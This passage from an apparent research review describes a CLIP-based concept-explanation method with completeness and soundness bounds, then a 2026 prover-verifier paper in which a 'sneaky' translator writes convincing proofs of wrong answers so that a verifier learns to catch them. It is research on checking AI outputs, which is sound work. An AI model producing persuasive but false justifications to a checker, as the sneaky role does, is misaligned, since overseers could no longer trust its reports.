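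The explanation is now a list of concepts, such as those that indicate a coffee mug, which is easier to read than scattered pixels. But CLIP computes each score from the whole image, so the list doesn't show which pixels mattered, and a score may reflect something other than its label. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that the method inherits CLIP's biases. They extend the bound to many classes by treating each class against all the others, but state that κ and α cannot in general be estimated from data. They therefore use the theory to motivate measuring completeness and soundness, and don't claim a numerical guarantee for their networks.

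*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) applies completeness and soundness to a different task, checking a solver's answers. A faithful translator writes a convincing proof of the solver's answer, a sneaky translator writes a convincing proof of a wrong answer, and a verifier learns to tell the two kinds of proof apart. The paper's theorem guarantees both properties only at an equilibrium of the game, whereas the Merlin-Arthur bound does not assume an equilibrium.
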